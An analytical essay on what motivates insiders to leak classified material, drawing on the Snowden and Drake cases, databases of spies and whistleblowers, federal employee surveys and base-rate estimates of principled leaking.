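By the time Clapper testified, Snowden had been copying files for eight months and had been in touch with journalists for three. The testimony may still have settled his decision to leak them. It also came before he took one of the most important documents, a secret court order for the phone company Verizon's call records, dated 25 April 2013. He told the South China Morning Post that he had taken the Booz Allen job to get at more material, so he gained some of his access after he had already come to see the secrecy as illegitimate.

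The committee attributed Snowden's downloading to a quarrel at work. He had installed a software patch that crashed servers at several NSA sites. When a manager sent a sarcastic email about it, Snowden replied to everyone and copied in a senior executive. He was reprimanded, and the mass downloading began three weeks later. The timing is weak evidence of revenge, because Snowden apologised within days and the manager accepted. Reuters also reported in 2013, citing officials, that he had started downloading in April 2012, before the quarrel.

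The co-worker's memory from about 2009–10 is a better clue. According to the committee, the co-worker remembered Snowden saying that it was illegitimate for the government to obtain data on people's personal computers. Another co-worker, from his time in Hawaii, remembered him defending Chelsea Manning but having no qualms about the legality of the NSA's mission. Both memories are second-hand at best, because committee staff did not interview Snowden or his colleagues and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with those colleagues. Still, the committee had no interest in making Snowden look principled, so the first memory deserves some weight.

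If this account is accurate, Snowden objected to the surveillance at least a year and a half before he took any documents, and kept working for the agency during that time. A survey of NSA contractors in 2010 might have counted him among the insiders who judge the secrecy illegitimate but don't leak.

### The one email

In March 2014 Snowden told the European Parliament that he had reported the programmes to more than ten officials and that none of them had acted. Good Morning America reported that he told NBC he had raised his concerns with co-workers and superiors, many of whom were "shocked". The NSA responded in May by releasing a single email.

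Snowden sent the email after a training course on the rules that protect Americans' communications. One slide seemed to give presidential executive orders the same rank as laws passed by Congress, and he asked whether an order could override a statute. An NSA lawyer replied that it could not and invited him to call, but he never did. An article in Lawfare, which covers national security law, backed the agency's view that this was a question about training material and not a complaint. The question had some bearing on Snowden's later accusation that the NSA hid some of its collection from Congress under an executive order, but he didn't mention that in the email.

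The agency's account was not complete either. VICE News' *Snowden Tried to Tell NSA About His Concerns* drew on more than 800 pages of internal records that its reporters obtained through a lawsuit. On the day the email came out, officials were still finding other contacts between Snowden and the agency's compliance staff. In one, he had gone to a training officer's desk to complain about trick questions in a test on surveillance law. The training officer dated this visit to April 2013, but the House committee dated it to June 2012. A senior official apologised to the NSA's director for telling him the email was the only contact. The records do not, however, show Snowden objecting to a surveillance programme in any of these contacts.

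Snowden may have objected in conversation. Some colleagues told investigators that they had discussed the Constitution and internet privacy with him, but the NSA did not count this as raising concerns, because nobody recalled him naming a programme. Snowden said the agency was holding back older emails and chat logs, according to VICE News. PBS reported that Keith Alexander, the agency's former director, said it could find nobody Snowden had told in person. The lack of witnesses is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who admitted hearing Snowden's doubts and doing nothing about them might have been in trouble too. One co-worker who had shared login details with him lost a security clearance and resigned.

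The timing of the email counts against Snowden more than its wording does. As an NSA investigator pointed out, he sent it four months after he first wrote to Greenwald, so it can't show that he tried raising his concerns internally first. He may have complained earlier, but nobody has produced a record of it. The evidence that Ellsberg approached Fulbright and McGovern doesn't depend on his own word in the same way.

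The House committee argued that Snowden could have come to it, anonymously if he feared retaliation. But the congressional intelligence committees already oversaw the phone-records programme in secret, and a secret court had repeatedly approved it. Complaining to them would not have given the public a say. That might explain why he wouldn't have bothered, but it doesn't support his claim that he tried.

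### The size of the collection, and the journalists as filters

The strongest criticism of Snowden concerns what he took. The committee reported that he removed about 1.5 million documents. It said the vast majority had nothing to do with electronic surveillance, privacy or civil liberties, and that most concerned military, defence and intelligence programmes of interest to America's adversaries. He used tools that automatically copied whole sections of the internal network. He also searched colleagues' personal drives. A principled objection to mass surveillance doesn't explain why he searched the drives of people deciding on a job he had applied for, looking for files about the hiring.

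The figure of 1.5 million is doubtful. Barton Gellman, one of the four journalists who received files from Snowden, attacked the committee's findings in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*, pointing out that senior intelligence officials had admitted they were guessing. One said they assumed Snowden had taken everything he could reach, and another said the NSA could count only what he had touched and might have downloaded. British officials gave a firmer figure for part of the collection, saying that material the police seized from Greenwald's partner in August 2013 included some 58,000 British intelligence documents. The journalists therefore held at least tens of thousands of files, and Snowden may have taken many more.

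Snowden dismissed the report on Twitter. According to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016), he conceded that he might have been a pain to work with but said the committee had established nothing worse. He also denied its allegation that he was in contact with Russian intelligence. His answer on the unrelated files dates from 2013, when he told The Guardian that he had evaluated every document he disclosed and was relying on journalists to publish only what served the public interest.

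Snowden cannot have read 1.5 million documents. At one a minute, eight hours a day, that would take more than eight years, and he had about ten months. Even 58,000 would have taken four months of eight-hour days on top of his job. At best he sorted files by type and left the close reading to other people.

The journalists do seem to have been selective about what they published. By August 2016, according to the committee, news organisations had published or referred to less than a tenth of one percent of the documents, or fewer than 1,500 if the total is right. The committee meant this as a warning about how much was still unpublished. But the journalists could filter only what reached the public through them. Snowden himself showed the South China Morning Post details of computers in Hong Kong and mainland China that the NSA had hacked, and a complaint about spying on Americans does not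 easily justify revealing foreign intelligence targets. The four journalists also could not guarantee that no foreign service would steal the archive from them.

The damage is hard to judge from outside. The committee reported the loss of intelligence sources that had saved American lives and repair costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but the government blacked out most of the supporting detail. The committee also said the intelligence agencies had assessed only a small part of the collection.

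People also disagree about what to count as damage. After Gellman and a colleague reported that the NSA was tapping the links between technology companies' data centres, Google, Yahoo and others encrypted those links. The NSA lost a source of intelligence, and Gellman asks whether that was harm or a proper response to overreach. Someone who thinks the NSA should not have been tapping the links won't regret the loss.

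### What judges said about the phone records

The Verizon order revealed a programme that collected records of Americans' calls in bulk every day. The records listed numbers, times and durations but not what anyone said. The government relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it demand records relevant to an authorised investigation. It argued that all the records were relevant, because a search through all of them might turn up a terrorist's contacts.

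In December 2013 one district judge ruled against the programme, and eleven days later another upheld it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. Clapper*. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the Second Circuit reversed the ruling that upheld the programme, holding that Congress had never authorised collection on this scale. It did not decide whether the programme was constitutional or order the NSA to stop. The programme ended later that year after Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, according to Setzer's *NSA Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful, Appeals Court Rules* (2020).

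The other main ruling came in a terrorism case that officials had used to defend the programme. A jury had convicted four Somali immigrants in California over $10,900 meant for al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group. Soon after the leaks, Sean Joyce, the FBI's deputy director, told Congress that the bureau could not have reopened its investigation without a tip from the NSA's phone records. In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), three Ninth Circuit judges held that the collection of phone records had broken the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and might have violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. They still upheld the convictions. After reading the classified file, they found that investigators had not needed the phone records to justify the wiretap that produced the main evidence. They wrote that any contrary impression officials had given the public was inconsistent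 with the classified record. In February 2025 the court refused to rehear the case.

These rulings support Snowden on one important point, that secrecy had kept the programme out of ordinary courts. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had thrown out a challenge to a different surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was monitoring them. The Verizon order supplied that kind of proof for phone records, and the lawyers for the four Somalis learned of the programme only after the trial. Outsiders could not challenge a programme they didn't know about, and Snowden could see that without predicting how any court would rule.

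The rulings are weaker evidence that Snowden judged the law well. He copied the files years before either appeal court ruled, on a question that divided federal judges, so he could easily have been wrong. Both courts ruled only on phone records, and their reasoning doesn't justify taking files on military operations. On Delmas's view of his case, the opposite ruling would not have refuted him either.

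No court has tried Snowden himself. Federal prosecutors charged him in June 2013 with theft of government property and two offences under the Espionage Act. He was trying to reach Ecuador when the United States revoked his passport, which left him stranded in Moscow. He has said that he would return if he could argue to a jury that he acted in the public interest, a defence that the Act does not allow. In a civil case over his memoir, a federal judge found that he had broken his secrecy agreements and awarded the government more than $5 million.

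Russia gave Snowden asylum in 2013 and citizenship in 2022. He still lives in Moscow, and his wife and children are applying for Russian citizenship, his lawyer said in Lenta.ru's *Адвокат рассказал о получении российского гражданства женой и детьми Сноудена* (2026).

### From disagreement to rejecting secrecy

In Ellsberg's case the two beliefs are easy to tell apart. He thought the war was failing by 1967, leaked figures to change the policy in 1968, and began copying the study in the autumn of 1969, just after reading it. He learned from it mainly that presidents had known better and had misled Congress and the public.

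Snowden's opposition to the phone-records programme is harder to separate from his objection to secrecy. Everyone knew about the Vietnam War, so a person could oppose it without objecting to classified documents. Hardly anyone outside the government knew about the phone-records programme, so once Snowden thought the public should have a say in it, he was already objecting to the secrecy. By his own account, he too was moved by evidence of deceit, first in the inspector general's report and then in Clapper's testimony.

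Discovering that officials lie to the people who are supposed to check them may both turn an insider against secrecy and destroy his faith in internal channels. Niels Bohr deferred to Roosevelt and Churchill even after they turned him down. An insider who had discovered such lies would find it harder to defer to officials or to see any use in complaining to them.

Both men explained their motives afterwards, and their accounts may be self-serving, since exposing a lie is a more flattering reason to leak than a quarrel with a manager. Ellsberg's behaviour at the time fits his explanation closely. Snowden's fits less well, because he had been copying documents for months before the testimony he called his breaking point.

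Reading about deceit doesn't turn everyone into a leaker. The analysts on the Vietnam study knew what was in their own volumes, but only Daniel Ellsberg gave the study to the press. Leslie Gelb, who ran the project, didn't agree that the study was a record of lies. He thought it mostly showed officials who believed in the war they were fighting.

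## What databases of spies, leakers and whistleblowers show

Hall, Ellsberg and Snowden are famous partly because they were unusual, so their stories may be a poor guide to leakers in general. Some researchers have instead collected every case they could find and coded each one the same way. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, a US Defense Department office, has done this for spies since the 1980s. Its first report, *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992), covered 117 people found in public sources. Later reports raised the total to 150 in 2002 and 173 in 2008, and *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) covered 209.

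Most of the 209 people were convicted, but Herbig also includes some who were never tried despite clear evidence against them. She sorts their crimes into five types: classic espionage for a foreign government, leaks, acting as an unregistered foreign agent, breaking export controls, and economic espionage (stealing trade secrets).

The results for a given period can change from one report to the next, because spies from earlier years keep coming to light and Herbig widened the range of crimes covered. In the 2008 report, as summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), 80% of spies who had started since 1990 received no payment. In the 2017 report, the figure was 68%.

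### How the coders judged motive

The coders relied on press accounts, biographies and other published work, and interviewed nobody. They ranked each person's motives as primary, secondary or tertiary, which Herbig calls a subjective judgement. She prefers evidence from the time of the crime, but for some people the only evidence is what they said after their arrest. The table shows how many people had each motive as their primary one, followed in brackets by how many had it at any rank.

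| Motive | Began 1947–79 (68 people) | Began 1980–89 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 (41) | 47 (58) | 25 (37) |
| Divided loyalties | 15 (17) | 13 (18) | 24 (30) |
| Disgruntlement | 12 (17) | 5 (22) | 10 (20) |
| Ingratiation | 5 (6) | 7 (12) | 7 (22) |
| Coercion | 5 (7) | 0 (2) | 0 (2) |
| Thrills | 1 (10) | 1 (10) | 0 (5) |
| Recognition | 0 (2) | 1 (7) | 1 (18) |

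Money played some part for 37 of the 67 people (55%) in Herbig's most recent group. Her summary gives a figure of 28%, which is money's share of all the motives her coders recorded. Mixed motives became more common over time. In the earliest group, 24 of the 68 people had more than one motive, compared with 45 of the 67 in the most recent group.

None of these categories is an objection to secrecy. The closest is divided loyalties, which Herbig defines as a commitment to another country or cause that the person puts ahead of the United States. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at an army weapons centre, let an Israeli official photograph classified documents in his basement. He told the judge that he thought he was helping Israel without harming the United States. He could want Israel to have the secrets and still accept that America was entitled to keep them from everyone else.

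Because the definition of divided loyalties mentions a "cause", the coders may have put some principled leakers in this category. Herbig attributes the category's growth after 1990 partly to the addition of leak cases. But only seven people in the latest group were leakers, so at least 23 of the 30 with divided loyalties were not. The growth of this motive is therefore not evidence that principled leaking became more common.

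The same research centre later separated the two ideas somewhat better. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people convicted of taking Defense Department material without permission. It found that money was a motive for 40 of them, ideology for 25, and divided loyalty between two countries for nine. Its ideology category includes opposition to a government policy, but still does not distinguish people who oppose a policy from those who think officials had no right to hide it. Only three of the 83 gave anything to journalists.

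### Seven leakers

All seven of Herbig's leakers were arrested or investigated between 2005 and 2013. Prosecutors had brought few leak cases before 2009, so the lack of earlier leakers in the data mostly reflects prosecutors' decisions.

Herbig's decisions about whom to count also matter because the group is so small. She leaves out Ellsberg because she mistakenly believes the government did not prosecute him. He stood trial until the judge dismissed the case. She leaves out Snowden because no court has tried him, although the 209 include eight people who defected before anyone could prosecute them. She counts Samuel Morison, who sent two classified photographs to a British military magazine in 1984, as a classic spy because the recipients were British. Adding these three men would raise the number of leakers from seven to ten.

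According to Herbig, leaks differ from classic espionage mostly in who receives the information. The motives also seem to differ. Money was the main motive for 25 of the 67 people in the latest group, but Herbig does not include it among the motives common to the seven leakers. Five of the seven strongly objected to something they saw at work, and five enjoyed playing the expert. Three did both, so only Chelsea Manning and Matthew Diaz objected without enjoying the role of expert.

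Diaz is the clearest example of a principled leaker among the seven. He was a Navy lawyer at the Guantanamo Bay detention camp in 2004, when the Supreme Court ruled that the detainees could challenge their detention in court. The Pentagon still refused to give their names to lawyers who wanted to represent them. On his last day there, in January 2005, Diaz hid a printout of 551 names in a valentine and mailed it to a civil rights lawyer in New York, who turned it over to a court. He went to prison for six months. He objected to the secrecy itself, because the detainees could hardly use their right to a lawyer while their names were secret.

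The other objectors were mainly trying to change a policy. Lawrence Franklin, a Pentagon specialist on Iran, thought the government was taking the Iranian threat too lightly, and passed information to two pro-Israel lobbyists. He also asked one of them to recommend him for a White House job. Shamai Leibowitz, an FBI translator, gave a blogger transcripts of wiretaps on the Israeli embassy because he feared that Israel would attack Iran and thought its lobbying in America went too far.

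John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, confirmed on television in 2007 that the agency had used waterboarding, which he called torture but defended as useful. He was convicted for a separate disclosure, revealing a covert officer's name to a reporter. By the time he was in prison, he called himself a whistleblower on torture. As with Hall, his later explanation was more principled than his earlier one.

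Vanity seems to have mattered more for the remaining two. Donald Sachtleben, a retired FBI bomb technician working as a contractor, told a reporter about a bomb from a foiled plot in Yemen. Stephen Kim, a State Department contractor, discussed intelligence on North Korea with a Fox News reporter who flattered him. Kim later signed a statement that he was not a whistleblower. Herbig codes all seven as volunteers, compared with 60% of everyone in the latest group. The label fits Kim poorly because the reporter cultivated him over several months, much as an intelligence officer might cultivate a source.

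### Thirty whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers whistleblowers rather than convicted spies. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each, reading interviews and news reports to fill in 58 items of information.

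Of the 30 people, 26 had a moral motive and four were unclear, so the share with a moral motive is between 87% and 100%. Ten had a grudge, 11 did not and nine were unclear, so the share with a grudge is between 33% and 63%. At least six people had both motives, because 26 and 10 add up to six more than 30. Between 7% and 37% had only a moral motive.

Whistleblowers have a reason to claim good motives. Beri and Baker tried to allow for this by comparing several people's accounts and asking what each person stood to gain. They also cite a 2010 study in which Kesselheim and colleagues found that people who had sued drug companies for fraud were motivated mainly by integrity, justice and altruism, even though a successful suit could bring them a large payment.

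A harder problem to fix is that lists of notable whistleblowers consist of people whom others already regard as having exposed wrongdoing. A high share with moral motives is therefore unsurprising. Beri and Baker found no case that clearly lacked a moral motive, so their sample cannot show whether people with a moral motive behave differently from people without one.

People can also act from a moral motive without believing that secrecy is illegitimate. The sample includes Manning, but its cases most often concern fraud and safety violations. An engineer who reports a dangerous reactor wants it repaired and may have no opinion about official secrets.

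Half the sample, 15 people, first reported to someone outside the organisation, and at least 25, or 83%, eventually did. So at least ten people reported internally first and later went outside. They were not necessarily leakers, because an outside party can be a regulator or a court.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small, contains only people who reported successfully, and favours famous cases. They think the bias towards famous cases explains why only 13% sought anonymity, since a named whistleblower makes a better news story. The same bias could make moral motives look more common than they are, if journalists prefer sympathetic heroes.

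### The people who kept quiet

Both databases include only people who spied, leaked or reported wrongdoing. They therefore cannot show how many of the people who judged secrecy illegitimate went on to leak, and neither can interviews with the leakers in the invented organisation.

Even if Herbig had coded all seven leakers as objecting to secrecy, those cases alone would not show whether the belief was a useful warning sign, because that depends on how many of their colleagues shared it. It would be a strong sign if 1% did and almost useless to a security officer if 90% did.

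Comparing each leaker with colleagues who had seen the same documents would help. Beri and Baker collected some information on colleagues who stayed silent and used it when judging motives. They did not release it as separate data because it was too sparse and imprecise.

### A rough base rate

Dividing the number of known principled leakers by the number of clearance holders gives a very rough base rate for principled leaks. For the ten years from 2004 to 2013, a strict count in the United States would include Diaz, Manning and Snowden. A generous count would reach eight by adding Franklin, Leibowitz, Kiriakou, Thomas Drake of the NSA and Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who told The New York Times about warrantless wiretapping.

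The number of people who could have leaked is also uncertain. The October 2012 count of 4.9 million clearances was only the third official total ever prepared, according to FAS's *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*. The total peaked at 5.1 million in 2013 and fell to 4.2 million in 2015, according to FAS's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*. A reasonable guess is an average of 4 million over the decade, or 40 million person-years of holding a clearance.

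Counting undetected leakers would raise the rate, possibly by a lot. Herbig reports that agencies referred 153 leaks to the Justice Department between 2005 and 2009, a pace of about 300 every ten years. Investigators identified 14 suspects and indicted none. Nobody knows how many of the leaks were principled, so the table includes one estimate that assumes a tenth were and another that assumes all were. Both treat each leak as the work of a different person.

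| Assumption | Principled leakers in ten years | Yearly rate among clearance holders |
|---|---|---|
| Strict count of known cases | 3 | 1 in 13 million |
| Generous count of known cases | 8 | 1 in 5 million |
| A tenth of referred leaks | 30 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| All referred leaks | 300 | 1 in 130,000 |

The last row is almost certainly too high for the referred leaks, since officials often leak to win an argument or please a reporter, and one person can leak many times. But agencies don't refer every leak, so the true number could still be above 300.

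A clearance also doesn't mean that someone has seen a secret worth objecting to. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), 4.2 million people were eligible for classified information, and 2.9 million of them had access. Counting only people with access would raise each rate by about 40%, and counting only those who knew about a particular disputed programme would raise it far more. At Los Alamos, one principled leaker in a staff of about 1,400 works out at a yearly rate more than a thousand times the generous rate given here, though Los Alamos is a place that people study because it had spies.

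Even a tiny rate of principled leaking can matter in a large organisation. Early in the 2026 fiscal year, about 5.5 million Americans were eligible for a clearance, according to the recruitment site ClearanceJobs. At a rate of 1 in 5 million a year, roughly one of them would leak on principle each year.

The base rate also limits how well belief can predict leaking. Suppose 1% of the 4 million clearance holders, or 40,000 people, thought a secret they kept was illegitimate. With eight leakers in ten years, about 1 in 50,000 of these believers would leak each year. If all 300 referred leaks came from different believers, the rate would be about 1 in 1,300. Either way, nearly all believers would keep the secret.

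The belief would be a much better predictor if it were very rare. If only 40 clearance holders held it at any one time, eight leakers in ten years would mean that 2% of believers leaked each year. The belief seems unlikely to be that rare, given how many NSA employees reportedly opposed the domestic surveillance programme, though some of them may have accepted its secrecy. The databases give good reason to think that moral objections are common among people who disclose, usually alongside other motives such as ambition or a grudge. But they don't show how many people felt the same way and said nothing, and the estimate of how well the belief predicts leaking depends mostly on that number.

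## Whether leakers try internal channels first

An insider's opinion of secrecy is hard to observe, but a complaint to a manager or an inspector general leaves a record. If most principled leakers complain first without result, an ignored complaint might be a better warning sign than the opinion itself. Thomas Drake's case seems to fit this pattern, because he and four allies spent more than two years on an official complaint before he spoke to a newspaper.

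### Thomas Drake and the inspector general

Three NSA employees, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Ed Loomis, developed a prototype surveillance system called ThinThread. The agency's director, Michael Hayden, chose a larger programme called Trailblazer instead. According to The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017), he rejected ThinThread because government lawyers doubted it would work on a global scale and worried it would collect too much data on Americans.

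The three developers left the NSA in October 2001. Patrick Eddington, a former congressional adviser who sympathises with them, says they had learned that the agency was using parts of ThinThread, without its privacy safeguards, to monitor Americans without warrants. In September 2002 they and Diane Roark, a Republican on the staff of the House Intelligence Committee, complained to the Defense Department's inspector general. According to Washingtonian's *Indictment Continues Obama Administration's War on Leaks* (2011), Drake, a senior NSA official, did not sign the complaint but gave information to the investigation. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* records his later testimony that he had visited the auditors' office about 12 times in 18 months.

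The Department of Defense Inspector General issued *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* in December 2004. The NSA rejected two of the audit's six recommendations and accepted only parts of the other four. Many interviewees had asked the auditors to withhold their names because they feared reprisal by managers. According to the Project On Government Oversight's *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste*, the audit supported many of Drake's allegations, but the public saw none of it until the watchdog group obtained a copy years later.

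Wiebe told The Intercept that the group had talked about going to the press, which they called "the nuclear option". Washingtonian's sources said that when the inspector general did not release the report, everyone involved realised official channels would not give their concerns the attention they wanted. In 2006 the Baltimore Sun ran a series of articles with inside information about the NSA. Drake later admitted to the FBI that he had given the reporter unclassified material, some of it marked for official use only, and might have passed on something classified.

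In July 2007 FBI agents searched the homes of Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark, and that November they searched Drake's. Prosecutors charged only Drake. In 2011 they dropped all ten felony counts when he pleaded guilty to exceeding his authorised use of a government computer, and the judge sentenced him to a year's probation and community service. Snowden has cited Drake's treatment as a reason not to trust official channels.

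The order of events supports the idea that a failed complaint can lead to a leak. Drake complained through the internal channel, the audit largely backed him, little seemed to change, and he went to a reporter. However, the developers had a stake in the dispute, since they had built the system that lost. Hayden dismissed the criticism as the grumbling of disgruntled employees, but the audit's findings make that hard to accept as a full explanation.

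It is less clear that the complaint was about secrecy. According to the auditors' summary, the group alleged that Trailblazer wasted money and that the NSA had ignored solutions to urgent problems and modified studies. emptywheel's blog post *Did Thomas Drake Include Privacy Concerns in His Complaints* found nothing about privacy in the court filings. The inspector general could have agreed with every allegation of waste without deciding whether the NSA had any right to monitor Americans in secret. Eddington says the developers also approached both congressional intelligence committees and the two official inquiries into the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that none followed up.

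### From managers to outsiders

Better evidence on the usual order of steps comes from people with much less dramatic complaints. *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) examines 1,000 cases from August 2009 to December 2010, drawn from calls to Public Concern at Work, a British charity that advises whistleblowers by phone. In 868 of them, the caller had already raised a concern at least once, typically about fraud, safety or an abuse of position. The study records whom each person told, for up to four attempts.

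| Attempt | People | Told someone inside | Told a union | Told someone outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 868 | 90% | 2% | 9% |
| Second | 484 | 72% | 4% | 24% |
| Third | 142 | 60% | 4% | 36% |
| Fourth | 22 | 45% | 5% | 50% |

About half started with their line manager. On the second attempt, the most common choice was someone higher in management. Those who went outside their workplace rarely went to the press. Only about four people told the media on their first attempt, and two on their second. Most of the others who went outside chose a regulator, a professional body or a similar organisation.

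After the first of these complaints, 84% of callers whose results were known said either that nobody had acted or that they had little confidence in the investigation. This figure probably overstates how often complaints fail, as Vandekerckhove and Phillips acknowledge, because people whose managers fix the problem have little reason to phone an advice line.

The rising share of outside reports also does not prove that people went outside because they were ignored. Only 142 of the 868 are known to have made a third attempt, and people that persistent may have been more willing to go outside from the start. But other research also suggests that people normally report internally first. An Australian study of public employees, which Vandekerckhove and Phillips describe, found that 97% of whistleblowing began inside the organisation and 90% stayed there. Powell (2021), in *The whistleblower stages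 model in British National Health Service Inquiries*, also found that most people reported internally first.

### Fear of reprisal and fear of being ignored

Insiders who say nothing may fear punishment or think a complaint would achieve nothing. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, has asked about both reasons since the 1980s. According to GAO's *Whistleblower Protection*, 69% of employees in the board's 1983 survey who knew of fraud, waste or abuse had not reported it. Of those, 53% thought nobody would correct the problem and 37% feared reprisal.

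The results were similar nine years later. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993) covered 13,432 employees, 18% of whom had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the previous year. Half of these witnesses had reported it to someone other than a friend, relative or co-worker. Of those who had not, 59% thought nothing would be done and 33% feared retaliation. Only 10% thought nothing *could* be done, so most of those who expected no action doubted their managers' willingness to act rather than their ability.

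The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) reports a 2010 survey that asked more than 40,000 employees what would affect their decision if they saw wrongdoing the next day. The most common worry, at 74%, was whether they had enough proof. The belief that nothing would be done mattered to 54%, and the fear of suspension, demotion or dismissal to 37%. Most of these employees had not seen any wrongdoing, so their answers are predictions and are not directly comparable with those from 1992.

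The Board concluded that employees care more about whether the agency will act than about what might happen to them, but its evidence is a little weaker than it looks. In the 2011 report, 90% of employees thought it important that someone would correct the problem, and 62% thought the same of protection from reprisal. The 62% looks like a misprint, because the answers behind it in the appendix add up to 77% instead of 100%. The true figure is probably about 85%, which would make the gap quite small.

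Employees also had good reason to be afraid. In both 1992 and 2010, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had faced reprisals or threats. The share of all employees who had seen or suffered retaliation for whistleblowing rose from 8.1% in 2010 to 14.3% in 2016, then fell to 6.5% in 2021, according to the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023). The 2021 figure is provisional because the Board has since revised that year's data without updating the 2023 report, according to its *Already Existing Reports that used the Original Merit Principles Survey 2021 Data* (2025).

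The two reasons for silence should affect leaking differently. Someone who is afraid to complain to a manager will usually be more afraid to leak, since leaking can mean prison, unless the leak seems safely anonymous. Expecting managers to do nothing is a reason to avoid the internal channel, but it doesn't deter anyone from going to a journalist, who might do something. An agency that reduces only the fear of reprisal could therefore fail to address the more important cause of leaks. The surveys can't test this because they had no question about whether the silent witnesses would consider leaking.

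### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that a dissatisfied member of an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more willing to speak up, especially if they think they can make a difference. Joseph Rotblat chose exit when he left the bomb project at Los Alamos, while Niels Bohr chose voice when he lobbied Roosevelt and Churchill. Binney, Wiebe and Loomis used both when they left the NSA and then complained about it.

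Exit does little for an insider who objects to secrecy. Unlike a customer who can switch products, an official who resigns still has to keep the secret, and the policy continues. If internal voice fails too, the insider can give up or leak, which is a way of voicing the objection to outsiders. Loyalty can discourage leaking if the insider feels loyal mainly to the agency, or encourage it if they feel loyal mainly to the Constitution, as Snowden said he did.

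An ignored complaint also gives the insider evidence about the institution. Suppose an employee thinks there is an 80% chance that the agency is the kind that corrects its mistakes. Suppose too that such an agency acts on 80% of sound complaints, while a bad agency acts on only 20%. If the agency ignores a sound complaint, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agency corrects itself | complaint ignored) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

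A second ignored complaint would lower the figure from 50% to 20%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two ignored complaints could make a fairly trusting employee cynical. A channel that ignores complaints can be worse than no channel, because without it the employee might have stayed at 80%.

The calculation assumes that the two people who received the complaints decided independently. A second complaint to the same manager would reveal much less, which may be one reason British whistleblowers tended to look for someone more independent each time. The calculation also assumes that the complaint was sound. Agencies rightly reject some complaints, and an employee who never considers that theirs might be one of them will lose faith too quickly.

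Retaliation may change people's minds even more than silence does. According to Vandekerckhove and Phillips, Rothschild and Miethe interviewed more than 200 American whistleblowers and found that many had expected managers to fix the problem. Reprisals convinced them that they were morally right and made them more determined. But failing internally can also discourage people from going further. When researchers asked Israeli nurses how they would respond to a danger to patients, the nurses were less willing to report it at each further step, from the wrongdoer to an ethics committee, a professional body and finally the press.

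### Complaints as a warning sign

Some leakers try internal channels first and others don't. Ellsberg, Manning and Drake all did, though Manning's complaint had little to do with most of what she leaked. Nobody has found a record of Snowden or Hall objecting to the secrecy through an official route. In Beri and Baker's random sample of whistleblowers, half went outside their organization first.

Even if 60% of leakers complain internally first, complaining is a useful warning sign only if few other people do it. In the 2010 survey, 11.1% of federal employees had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, and a third of those, or about 3.7% of all employees, had told their immediate supervisor. If the same share of clearance holders complain, a complainant would be about 16 times as likely to leak as the average clearance holder (60% divided by 3.7%).

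Internal complaints are a poor way to pick out leakers because so few clearance holders leak. At the earlier generous estimate of one principled leaker a year for every 5 million clearance holders, about 1 in 300,000 complainants would leak. At the highest estimate, 1 in 130,000, about 1 in 8,000 would. These figures are only rough because the 60% comes from five famous cases, but no plausible correction would change the conclusion.

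In the 2010 survey, 0.6% of witnesses told the news media, while 33.4% told their supervisor. So fewer than 2% of those who told a supervisor could also have gone to the media. The survey did not include the CIA and mostly concerned waste, so it is weak evidence about classified material. But people are presumably more cautious about leaking official secrets than about exposing a badly run programme.

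Many people who believe they have been punished for speaking up still turn to another internal channel, even though they have unusually good reasons to lose faith in such channels. The Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against whistleblowers, received between 874 and 1,140 complaints of it a year from 2009 to 2012, according to figures on the website of the EEOC, the federal agency for job discrimination.

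Treating complainants as suspects would also do damage. The investigation of Drake's group apparently grew out of the search for the people who told The New York Times about warrantless wiretapping. Thomas Tamm, one of the newspaper's sources, had no part in the group's complaint. If investigators looked at the group because its members had complained, the complaint led them to the wrong people, and their response discouraged other employees from complaining. Many unanswered complaints are better evidence that an agency has a problem than that a particular employee is about to leak.

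### What makes a channel credible

Insiders achieve little by complaining about a secret policy to the people who approved it, as Snowden would have done if he had gone to the congressional committees. The same would be true of an AI company employee who complained to the board about its own decision to withhold a model.

When a channel could settle an objection, it must first be independent of whoever made the disputed decision. The British callers were much more hopeful after telling someone independent. Of those who first told a line manager, 11% thought that the wrongdoing had stopped or that a serious investigation was under way, compared with 53% of those who first told a regulator, though only 19 people were in the regulator group. The Defense Department's inspector general was independent of the NSA, but both belonged to the same department.

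An independent office achieves little without the power to act. The inspector general could only recommend changes to Trailblazer, and the NSA refused them. An insider who thinks the public should decide needs a channel with a different power, the authority to declassify a document or publish a finding.

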